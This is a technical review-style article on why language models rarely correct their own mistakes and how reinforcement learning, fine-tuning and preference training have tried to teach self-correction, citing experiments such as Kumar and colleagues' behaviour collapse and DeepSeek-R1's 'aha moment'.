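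The experiment shows that training on suitable examples can remove much of the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of corrections in the training data caused the blind spot, since reasoning traces also teach a model to write longer and more careful solutions. Appending "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy on the benchmark from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model. This suggests that the ability to self-correct is present before any such training.

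### A mathematical theory that doesn't hold up

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, July 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Petrova and Vejsiu treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and multiply the matrices that describe how each token passes the disturbance to the next. The spectral radius ρ of the product is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the same product acts repeatedly, disturbances die out when ρ is below 1 and can grow when it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a marker such as "Wait" works if its relative strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

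The theory's assumptions poorly fit transformers, the architecture behind these models. The theory assumes that each token's state is the previous token's state plus an update. In a transformer, those additions run from layer to layer within one token, and attention passes information between tokens. The growth of disturbances also does not explain why an error would be easier to fix in the user's message than in the model's answer, or the reverse, because the same layers process both.

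The threshold has worse problems. The proof derives that the marker must be weaker than the threshold, then reverses the inequality without a valid argument. The theory predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any marker would work. The paper checks "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where the theory predicts no blind spot.

That leaves a reported correlation, in which conventionally fine-tuned models have a higher estimated ρ and a larger blind spot than reasoning models. Differences in training could produce both. Petrova and Vejsiu attribute the reasoning models' lower values to reinforcement learning, but one of their two examples, a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was trained through supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning traces. This example fits Tsui's explanation better than theirs.

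### The pull of a first guess

Reasoning models often have the opposite problem and keep reviewing answers that are already right. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace some of this reviewing to a quick guess the model forms when it reads the question. If its reasoning then leads to a different answer, the conflict sets off further review. To observe the guess, they made the model answer each question 64 times without reasoning first. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote over DeepSeek-R1's immediate answers was right for 3.3% of the problems, compared with 76.7% after reasoning. Across three models and three tests, responses were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the reasoned answer.

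Harder questions might produce both bad guesses and long responses, so Dang and colleagues tried two interventions on a distilled 14-billion-parameter model. First, they deleted the question from the prompt once the model reached an answer. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 54%, while accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on the easy tests and rose on the hard ones. However, this deletion removes more than the guess, because the model can no longer reread the question at all.

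The second intervention changes the guess itself, and it shows that the guess influences how much a model reviews. Dang and colleagues chose 500 letter-counting questions on which the model guessed well, and fine-tuned it on false statements about the answers. Its responses then averaged 455 tokens, compared with 355 after training on false statements about other questions, and its accuracy was 83.4% instead of 89.5%. Training on true statements had the reverse effect on questions the model guessed badly, cutting the length from 601 tokens to 412 and raising accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

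A model can therefore start reviewing an answer because it is surprising, even if the reasoning behind it is sound. That may be one reason why so many reflections only confirm an answer. It would also follow that the model scrutinizes a wrong answer less when it matches the model's guess, but Dang and colleagues didn't measure this. A direct test would compare how often a model corrects wrong answers that match its guess with how often it corrects those that conflict with it.

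The text a model has already written can also bias it towards the same answer. Zhou describes "hallucination snowballing", in which a model adds false statements to justify an early mistake. One way to test for this bias is to hide the text. Samanta and colleagues had models write questions about the facts and calculations in a solution, answer them without seeing the solution, and then compare those answers with it. The models flagged 59% of wrong answers this way, compared with 55% using the ordinary check, without raising more false alarms. The gain is small, so most missed errors seem to have another cause.

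### When the error starts in the picture

Vision-language models face the same difficulties and one more. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well five models trained with reinforcement learning can judge their own answers. Each model answered each question four or eight times. The final answer came either from a majority vote or from best-of-N with self-verification, in which the model saw all its responses and picked the best. The questions came from MathVista and a set of 754 geometry questions from GeoQA.

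When self-verification included the image, majority voting beat it in 19 of 20 comparisons. With eight responses on MathVista, the weakest model scored 56.4% by voting and 41.5% by choosing among its own responses, while the strongest, VL-Rethinker-7B, scored 75.6% and 73.9%. On GeoQA, VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 44.2% with a single answer and 27.5% when it chose among four, which is probably far worse than choosing at random. Wu and colleagues explain that such models tend to solve the question again instead of picking a response, so some of the gap has little to do with judgement.

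The conversational role can't explain these results, because the request presented the candidate responses as texts that someone else had supplied. The models chose badly even though their own answers appeared in the position where Tsui's models corrected errors best.

Wu and colleagues also tested verification with the image removed. Scores were higher without the image in 10 comparisons, lower in 9 and tied in one, and the average difference was only about 0.1 points. These results are more mixed than the paper's introduction, which reports that the models verified better without the image. The results suggest that these models got almost no benefit from the image during verification, but they don't show that images harm it.

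Checking only the written reasoning is a serious weakness when the first mistake is a misreading of the image. Suppose a chart shows 34 and the model writes 84. Every later step can follow correctly from 84, so the model will confirm the wrong answer if it rereads its text and redoes the arithmetic without looking at the chart again.

The visual tokens are still in context, so the model could in principle consult them again. Whether that helps depends on where the misreading happened. If the visual tokens contain the right number and the language model misread them, a second look might fix the error, although the written "84" is easier to copy. If the vision encoder lost the detail, a second look can't recover it, because the encoder processed the image only once and its output is fixed. The model would need new visual information, such as an enlarged crop. Comparing a plain request to look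 again with one that includes a crop would help tell these cases apart. A later section covers some training methods that provide visual feedback.

### How much each cause explains

These causes can operate together, and which matters most depends on the error. The blind spot matters most for mistakes that a model could easily fix, and it can be reduced by moving the error into the user's message, shifting the activations, appending "Wait" or fine-tuning on corrections. For a model's natural mistakes, the evidence points more towards limited knowledge and poor judgement. Models fixed at best about a tenth of these mistakes when they were moved into the user's message, and PaLM 2 failed to correct most of its wrong answers even when told where the error was.

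## Why does rewarding final answers rarely teach correction?

In principle, reinforcement learning could teach self-correction without any written examples. A response that repairs a wrong answer ends with a right one, so it earns a reward and becomes more likely. But four obstacles get in the way. Repairs are rare, many groups of rollouts give no training signal, a model can earn the same reward by getting its first answer right and leaving it alone, and a single reward covers both the first and final answers. These obstacles often occur together, but they have different causes.

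### Too few repairs to reward

When Ding and colleagues appended "Wait" to a trained model's responses, the model repaired 0.3% of its answers. Suppose training rollouts contain repairs at a similar rate. If a share q of rollouts contains a repair, a group of G rollouts has a 1 − (1 − q)^G chance of containing at least one.

| Rollouts with a repair | Groups of 8 with at least one | Groups of 16 with at least one |
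|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 4.6% | 31.4% | 52.9% |

At a repair rate of 0.3%, about 41 out of 42 groups of eight contain no repair to learn from. The real share of groups without one is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every problem is equally likely to produce a repair. If repairs cluster on a few problems, fewer groups contain one.

Prompting a model to correct itself during training doesn't help much. When Ding and colleagues did this in reinforcement learning, changes from wrong to right stayed below 1% of rollouts. Changes from right to wrong were also rare, so the model mostly kept its first answer.

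Even when a response corrects a mistake, a final-answer reward treats it the same as one that was right from the start. Suppose five of eight sampled responses end with the right answer, and one of those five corrected a mistake along the way. GRPO gives all five the same advantage, 0.77, so four of the five responses it makes more likely were right from the start.

Repairs are more common in some set-ups. The last row of the table uses the repair rate measured when a second prompt asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, the Google model Kumar and colleagues started from, to review its answers. At that rate, nearly a third of groups of eight would contain a repair. Training on final answers still didn't teach this model to correct itself, so the rarity of repairs can't be the only obstacle.

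### Groups with no signal

When a problem's rollouts all succeed or all fail, their advantages are zero. Wang and colleagues found that this became more common as they trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per problem. About 40% of problems produced a mixture of right and wrong answers at the start, but fewer than 20% did after 256 update steps.

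The decline occurs because the model becomes more consistent. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99.2% when p is 0.5, but only 7.7% when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Wang and colleagues argue that the shrinking supply of useful problems makes training unstable and lets the model settle on shallow reasoning too early.

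Vanishing advantages are a separate problem from sparsity. If four of eight rollouts answer correctly straight away and the other four fail, the group has a strong signal but no repairs. If all eight end with the right answer, every rollout has an advantage of zero, even one that got there by fixing a mistake.

GRPO gives rare successes a large weight, so a successful correction would affect training most on a problem that the model otherwise always fails. But on these problems, the model is also least likely to find the right answer at a second attempt. *MENTOR* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a certain kind of set of real numbers exists. All four rollouts wrongly answered "No", each with a different flawed argument. The failed attempts contain information about what the model misunderstands, but giving all four a reward of zero discards it.

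*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in a 14-billion-parameter model learning to fix bugs in whole software repositories. Nearly every group contained only failures, so the model had only rare and noisy successes to learn from. Within 30 steps, its output entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. The model ended up producing four tokens, although the task required code edits many lines long. This run wasn't meant to teach self-correction, but it shows that training on an almost absent signal can make a model worse.

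### Getting the first answer right and leaving it alone

Kumar and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would teach a model to correct its answers to maths problems. The model answered each problem twice, and both the reward and the training updates were based only on the second answer. The researchers expected the second answer to become better than the first.

The first and second answers improved together, and the gap between them didn't grow. The model quickly became less likely to change its answer at the second attempt, and soon it mostly repeated its first answer. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

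One explanation is that two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. A model can learn to improve its answer between the first attempt and the second, or to give the best possible first answer and leave it unchanged. Only the first strategy teaches the model to fix mistakes on new problems. But the same network writes both answers, so what it learns about solving problems at the second attempt carries over to the first. A large model can learn the answers to its training problems well enough that it has little left to correct, and then the reward no longer favours correction.

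Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known problem in meta-learning, where a model is trained to learn new tasks from a few examples. If the model can solve all its training tasks without the examples, it may never learn to use them. In self-correction, the first answer corresponds to the examples, and a model that can solve the problem directly doesn't need to use its first answer.

The two strategies earn exactly the same reward only if the model gets every training problem right at the first attempt. Until then, a model that also repaired its remaining errors would score higher. Training may still lead the model to leave its answers alone because doing so brings a much larger gain at the start. Before training, reviewing lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy by 11.2 points. The model would recover all 11.2 points if it simply stopped changing its answers, but only 4.6 if it doubled its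 repairs and went on spoiling correct answers at the same rate. Leaving answers alone is also easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to judge whether they are right.

In another run, Kumar and colleagues rewarded only a single answer per problem, then tested the model with the usual two turns. It scored 61.8% at first and 59.4% after review, a loss of 2.4 points compared with 11.2 before training. Most of the loss from reviewing disappeared without any training in correction, so a smaller loss is weak evidence that a model has learned to correct itself.

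### One reward for two answers

Another problem is that when training updates the whole response, both answers share one advantage. Rewarding a model for correcting a wrong first answer makes the correction more likely, but Ding and colleagues point out that it also makes the wrong answer more likely. If the model instead changes a right answer to a wrong one, the penalty falls on the right answer too.

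Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, analyse this problem for a model that gets up to K attempts and learns after each one whether it was right. This is correction with outside feedback, but the mathematics of credit is similar. The reward is 1 if any attempt succeeds, and the rollout stops at the first success. The credit that an attempt deserves is then

$$r + (1 - r)\,V$$

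where r is 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and V is the chance that a later attempt succeeds. A right attempt is worth 1, and a wrong attempt is worth only its chance of being repaired later.

Ildiz and colleagues prove that sharing one reward across all attempts gives the correct update on average, at least in a simpler relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but individual updates are noisier than with separate credit. This result weakens the objection that a shared reward reinforces wrong first answers. It does reinforce them when the model goes on to correct them, but most wrong answers are never corrected, and those rollouts push the other way. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, about 70% of right first answers led to a right final answer, compared with about 10% of wrong ones, so the shared reward favours right first answers overall. However, it doesn't clearly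 identify which part of a response earned the reward, and the resulting noise can easily obscure the signal for a rare behaviour such as correction.

In experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, giving each attempt separate credit improved learning on competition maths problems and mazes. However, the simple version of this method mostly improved the first attempt, because the model reached the second attempt less often as its first answers improved. A corrected version, which gives less weight to an attempt when later attempts would probably succeed anyway, produced the best second attempts.

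Separate credit isn't always better. Ildiz and colleagues also tested a task in which the model had to find the shortest valid path through a network of states. On this task, the model learned more slowly with the simple version of separate credit than with shared credit. They attribute this to shared credit rewarding failed first attempts that set up a later success.

Ding and colleagues directly tested the plain reward in single-pass correction. They first briefly trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with supervision to write both answers in one response, separated by the marker. They then trained it with GSPO on about 39,000 problems, with a reward of 1 if the second answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Accuracy before and after the marker was nearly identical at the start of the GSPO run, so the supervised training had apparently taught the format of a correction but not the skill. The two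 accuracies stayed nearly identical throughout the run.

The plain reward produced no net gain from correction, but this result doesn't show which obstacle was responsible, because sparse repairs, vanishing advantages and behaviour collapse would all produce the same two curves. Kumar and colleagues left the first answer out of the update in their two-turn experiment, and the gap still didn't grow. Removing shared credit therefore isn't enough to teach correction, though shared credit may still make it harder to learn.

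### DeepSeek-R1 and the "aha moment"

The best-known counterevidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, starting from a base model that had received no supervised training in reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer.

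The responses also used more reflective language. The number of reflective words, counted from a list of ten that three people chose, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The paper calls this an "aha moment", after a response in which the model stopped partway through its algebra and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

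These figures count words, so they don't show how often the model corrected an error. The responses also got longer over the same period, which would raise the count of listed words such as "but" and "however" even if the model reflected no more often per page. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, close to where the use of "wait" rose sharply, and attributes a jump in both accuracy and length to that change. Even the famous example doesn't show a correction, because the algebra printed before the interruption is correct and the lines after it begin the same derivation again.

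Reflective words and actual correction can also occur separately in other models. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result. In one, Zichen Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in responses before reinforcement learning began. In the other, Xie and colleagues saw complex self-correction develop without the human-sounding exclamations.

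d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro turned the "aha moment" into something they could count. A problem qualifies at a given point in training if the model has consistently failed it until then, has rarely changed its approach on it before, and now does better in the responses where it changes approach. Pooled over tasks and temperatures, only 1.79% of samples met this definition. Changes of approach also didn't become more helpful as training went on. But these were small models trained for at most 1,000 steps, with a tight limit on response length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and hardly used "wait" in the first 4,000, so the shorter runs may simply have ended too early.

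A behaviour that is too rare to learn in a small run may also be learnable in a very large one. DeepSeek's run used 512 rollouts per step, or about 5.3 million in total. If 0.3% of them contained a repair, the run would have included about 16,000 repairs. At the same rate, one pass through 39,000 problems with eight rollouts each, which is closer to the scale of the experiments on vision-language models, would include about 940.

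DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also trained under conditions that make behaviour collapse less likely. It could reason at length before answering, and it didn't have to state a complete first answer and then review it. On a hard problem, checking a step or trying another method is part of reaching the right answer, so the reward doesn't force a trade-off between checking and answering correctly the first time. The result is good evidence that rewarding final answers can encourage a model to check its work as it goes, but much weaker evidence that the model can repair an answer it has already stated.

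### Training strengthens habits the model already has

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the same kind of training works for some models and not for others. It compares two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, one way to reach 32 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps under identical conditions. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

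Before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this is why Qwen improved, since reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful responses. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on worked examples by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included these behaviours. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

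Two controls support this. Examples of the same length but filled with meaningless text left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%, so the gain didn't come from writing more. Examples that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama wasn't just learning solutions. Training then strengthened checking and backtracking, while two other habits in the examples, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, faded.

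The experiment supports the sparsity argument, because adding the behaviour before training removed much of the obstacle. However, it doesn't test self-correction directly. In Countdown, a model usually has to try several combinations, and it can check each one with simple arithmetic. It can't realistically rely on getting the first try right and leaving it alone, so training is unlikely to cause behaviour collapse. Late in training, Qwen even stopped commenting on its failed tries and silently tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so counting reflective words would have missed these repeated attempts.

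A small study of reasoning in Korean supports this. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied GRPO to models that were weak at reasoning in Korean. The trained models then received 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from MATH, a set of competition problems, along with wrong solutions. The training had not produced self-correction in Korean or improved Korean reasoning.

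### Why vision-language models reflect less

Wang and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning often makes text models reason at greater length on maths, but rarely does so for vision-language models. Models trained on questions about images didn't start writing "wait" on their own either. Replaying useful rollouts reduced the vanishing-advantage problem, but explicit self-correction still didn't appear consistently, so Wang and colleagues then forced the model to rethink during training.

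They leave the reason open, but note that their starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, didn't reflect on its reasoning before training either. That fits the findings of Gandhi and colleagues, since training would have had little reflection to amplify. The tasks may also matter, because if a model misreads a chart, more reasoning about the wrong number won't earn a reward, whereas rechecking an algebraic step often can. Training one copy of a vision-language model on maths problems as text, and another on the same problems as images, would help separate the two explanations. If reflection increased only in the copy trained on text, the starting model's lack of reflection couldn't be the whole reason.

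## Can a model learn correction from written examples?

If a model almost never corrects itself in its rollouts, researchers can collect corrections in advance and train the model to imitate them. Each example contains a problem, a wrong first answer, a request to review it, and a correct second answer. Supervised fine-tuning makes every token of the second answer more probable, given the text before it. Unlike a reward, this gives the model something to learn from in every example, even if it would rarely have produced the correction itself.

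### Two ways to collect corrections

In STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, a model trains on its own successful responses. Kumar and colleagues adapted it to correction. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer many MATH problems and review its answers, kept only the cases where a wrong answer became right, and fine-tuned the model on those. They ran three rounds of this.

Pair-SFT takes a wrong response and a right response to the same problem and puts the right one second, as if it were a correction. This doesn't require any successful repairs, so any problem that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails can supply an example. The drawback is that the right response is often just another solution, with no connection to the mistake before it.

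The table shows how the fine-tuned models did on 500 test problems. Two of the datasets also include examples in which both answers are right.

| Training examples | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Net change (points) | Wrong-to-correct | Correct-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with correct-to-correct examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
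| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with correct-to-correct examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training with STaR made reviewing more harmful than it had been before. This may be partly because the first answer was wrong in every training example, so the model never saw a case where it should keep its answer. Adding such cases cut losses (right answers made wrong) from 19.6% to 2.2%, but it also halved repairs (wrong answers made right). The missing cases can't fully explain the harm, because the original Pair-SFT data also lacked them and its losses were low. When Kumar and colleagues added correct-to-correct examples to Pair-SFT, no answers changed between right and wrong.

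Pair-SFT on its own did best, but its gain of 1.8 points is a net of only nine problems (27 wrong answers corrected and 18 right answers spoiled), which could easily be chance. The improvement over the base model is much larger, at 13 points, of which 12.2 come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 0.8 from correcting more wrong ones.

### Small edits

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much each model rewrote its answer, using the edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) divided by the combined length of the two answers. The base model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer. After either kind of fine-tuning, it made much smaller edits, and often none. Kumar and colleagues see this as a form of behaviour collapse, which they also found in reinforcement learning.

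Imitation may encourage this because a successful repair can share most of its text with the wrong answer. A model that copies its first answer would then predict most of the second one correctly, and the few tokens that fix the mistake would have little weight in the total training loss. This would apply more to STaR than to Pair-SFT, whose second answers are often separate solutions. Pair-SFT had a different problem, which was that even the size of its edits didn't carry over well from training problems to new ones.

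A small edit can still change whether an answer is correct. The model trained on plain STaR data changed a quarter of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Learning to fix an older model's mistakes

The wrong answers in a fixed dataset come from the model before training, so they match its mistakes less and less as it trains. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

Kumar and colleagues tested the Pair-SFT model throughout training on two sets of first answers, a fixed set from the original model and a set from the model in its current state. As training went on, the correction rate on the original model's answers rose for training problems and, slightly, for new problems, but the rate on the model's own current answers fell substantially.

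The Pair-SFT model's first answers were about as accurate on the test problems as the base model's. So although the same pattern would appear if training removed the easy mistakes and left only hard ones, that probably explains little of it here.

A test on programming problems gave a similar result. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Pair-SFT raised its success at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%. But on HumanEval, another set of coding problems, reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas the base model's had risen by 3.0. The two tests differ in their problems as well as in whose mistakes the model corrects, so the comparison isn't as clean as the one on maths. It still shows that a model's skill at repairing errors it is given is a poor guide to how well it corrects its own.

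Fresh examples reduce the mismatch, but Kumar and colleagues conclude that this doesn't prevent collapse. They also tried STaR on a model that had already had a first stage of reinforcement learning, designed to keep its two answers from becoming too alike. After STaR, reviewing raised the model's accuracy by 2.2 points, from 56.2% to 58.4%. After more reinforcement learning from the same starting point, reviewing raised it by 4.4 points, from 60.0% to 64.4%. A better starting point therefore helps, but the gain with imitation was half the gain with reinforcement learning.

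### More reflection in the examples, better first answers

Long responses from reasoning models are another source of examples, since they contain a lot of rechecking. Smaller models improve when they train on these responses, and Kang and colleagues tested whether the improvement comes from learning to self-correct.

They began with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B responses that gave the right answer more than six times before ending with it. They made six versions of each response, cut after the first through sixth candidate answers, and had the original model write a conclusion for each. This produced six datasets with increasing amounts of reflection, which they reduced to 28 million tokens each to equalize the amount of training text. The dataset with the least reflection covered 6,754 problems, and the one with the most covered 3,405.

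Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these datasets. When the training responses came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the most reflective data had an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least reflective. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and changes made after the first answer accounted for 0.3. The models trained on the most reflective data also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first try.

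This experiment provides limited evidence about correction. Every shortened response still reached the right answer, even those cut at the first candidate answer, so the added reflection must have almost entirely confirmed answers that were already correct. A model is unlikely to learn to correct mistakes from such examples.

A second experiment tests this more directly. Kang and colleagues found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a response containing a correction and one that only confirmed a right answer. They built five datasets, using the response with a correction for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems. After training Llama and Qwen models on these datasets, they measured how often the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one. The rate stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama, with no trend. It stayed between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, and the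 lowest figure came from the dataset made up entirely of responses with corrections. Final accuracy hardly changed either.

Adding corrections to the data didn't produce more corrections. This result applies to training a model to imitate whole responses, where one correction may appear among thousands of tokens of ordinary reasoning. Examples that single out the correction might work better, and several newer methods try this.

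### Learning from a better and a worse answer

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model what to write but not what to avoid. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse. A common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

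Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the better response and y⁻ is the worse one. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model favours the better response over the worse one more strongly than the frozen copy does.

A model's attempts to correct itself can supply pairs of preferred and rejected responses for training. He, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, had vision-language models answer multiple-choice questions about images and then review their answers. They kept the cases where the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The right answer was always the preferred response, so even a revision that made the answer wrong provided a useful pair. The models produced between 738 and 4,797 pairs each,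 from about 27,000 questions.

He and colleagues call their method Self-Correction Learning, but they designed it to make the model answer correctly straight away, not to train it to correct an earlier answer. In the DPO step, the prompt contains only the image and the question, so the model never sees a first answer to review. Averaged over eight test sets, the four models' accuracy when answering directly rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points. Five of those sets came from the same collections as the training questions, though the questions were different. These gains don't show whether the models got better at reviewing answers.

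He and colleagues also found that some of the apparent repairs were lucky guesses. For example, a model asked to look again at an image without a teapot might suggest that the teapot was behind a woman and conclude that there was one. If that answer happens to match the answer key, the revision enters the training data as a success. This is more likely with multiple-choice questions, because any switch from a wrong option has a fair chance of being correct.

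### Revising only the faulty part

*Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) trains a vision-language model to revise its answers. The paper first shows that an early mistake can sharply reduce existing models' accuracy. Another model inserted an error in the first half of a chain of reasoning, and two vision-language models, LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker, continued from there. Accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing. On MathVista, only about a tenth of the continuations contained words such as "wait" or "check".

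Training starts with 10,000 pairs, each made of a response from the model and an annotated response assumed to be better. The model learns both to write the better response directly and to produce it when shown the worse one. This method is close to Pair-SFT and shares its weakness of asking the model to rewrite the whole answer even if the beginning was fine.

The next stage uses what Ding and Zhang call a trajectory-level objective, which applies only to the end of the response:

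1. Take an annotated response and pick a step at random.
2. Keep everything before that step, add visual noise to the image, and let the model write a new ending.
3. Show the model the response with the worse ending, ask for a revision, and train it to prefer the original ending.
4. Show it the good response as well, and train it not to switch to the worse ending.

The last step trains restraint directly, and the model can learn from the shared beginning which parts to leave alone. The noise makes the model more likely to misread the image, so the examples can include visual errors as well as faulty reasoning. However, the new ending may still be correct.

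In the final stage, the model creates its own examples from 5,000 unlabelled questions per round. It answers each question and revises the answer three times. If all three revisions agree, the last one becomes the preferred response. The rejected response combines the beginning of the first answer with an ending written from a noisy image. This method relies on agreement instead of an answer key, so a mistake the model makes consistently can enter the data as a preferred response.

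The table shows average scores over eight test sets for the 11-billion-parameter model after each stage.

| Training stage | Direct answer | After three revisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.2 | 63.0 | +0.8 |
| Preference training | 63.2 | 64.4 | +1.2 |
| First self-training round | 63.9 | 65.1 | +1.2 |
| Second self-training round | 64.1 | 65.4 | +1.3 |

Revision improves the answers at every stage, which is better than most untrained models do. But between the first stage and the last, direct answers improved by 1.9 points, while the gain from revision grew by only 0.5. As in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, most of the improvement came from better first answers.

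A majority vote over eight separate answers scored 65.1, 0.3 points below three revisions, but took twice as long. These averages also don't separate the wrong answers that revision fixed from the correct answers it made wrong.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more encouraging. Ding and Zhang trained a model in three ways on the same 20,000 annotated examples, so the differences in score came from the training method. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 62.0, and revision lowered this to 61.8. With correction examples in the supervised stage, it scored 62.8 directly and 63.4 after revision. Adding preference training raised these scores to 63.2 and 64.4. The model became worse at correcting itself when it revised whole responses during self-training instead of just the endings.

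### Correcting one step at a time

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) narrows the correction to a single step of a maths solution. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a right next step over a wrong one, using an existing method, Step-DPO. The second stage uses only 8,416 examples, in which the wrong step is already in the text. The preferred continuation flags the problem with a phrase such as "Wait, something seems off" and gives the right step, while the rejected one continues from the mistake. A variant adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error.

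Training a model to imitate whole responses also makes the wrong steps in them more probable. This design avoids that by putting the wrong step in the prompt, so the model learns only how to continue after it.

Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K. Step-DPO alone raised it by 0.90 and 0.31 points, so the correction stage added about 0.2 and 0.4. With GPT-4o's explanations, the correction stage added about 0.5 points on each benchmark. Some of that gain may come from the four extra passes of training, which also show the model more correct steps. The paper doesn't compare answers before and after a correction, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the model fixing its mistakes.

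The paper does report a "self-correction rate", but it uses the term inconsistently. It defines the rate as the share of solutions that are right among those where the model tried to correct itself, but discusses it as if it measured how often the model tries. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 37.0% to 28.8% after training, or to 23.9% with explanations. This could mean that the model's attempts succeeded less often or that it made fewer of them, perhaps because it had become more selective. The rate rose for five of the seven models, but because of this ambiguity, the figures don't show whether they got better at correcting themselves.

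### Restarting an agent at its first mistake

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many turns by calling tools, such as a database or a booking service. Its mistakes can change the state of those tools, so a useful example of recovery has to start from the state the mistake left them in.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 557 simulated environments and deliberately made some tool calls fail. When an attempt at a task went wrong, a stronger model identified the first mistaken turn. The researchers then restored the environment to its state just before that turn, gave Qwen3-8B a hint about how to recover, and let it continue. They kept the attempt if it completed the task, but deleted the hint from the stored example, so the model learned to act as if it had worked out the recovery itself.

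Other examples restart the task with a hint, or insert an objection from a simulated user. The final dataset has 54,000 examples, including ordinary successes. Qwen3-8B wrote all the responses it later trained on, which reduces the distribution shift between the examples and its own outputs, although the examples still come from the model before training.

After this training and a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model's average score on five tests of tool use rose from 40.2 to 58.6. On a separate benchmark with unreliable tools and confusing users, disruptions derailed the trained model in 28.5% of attempts, down from 56.1% before training. Removing the restart examples lowered the score more than removing any other component, from 45.9 to 41.3 on one half of the benchmark and from 12.3 to 8.9 on the other.

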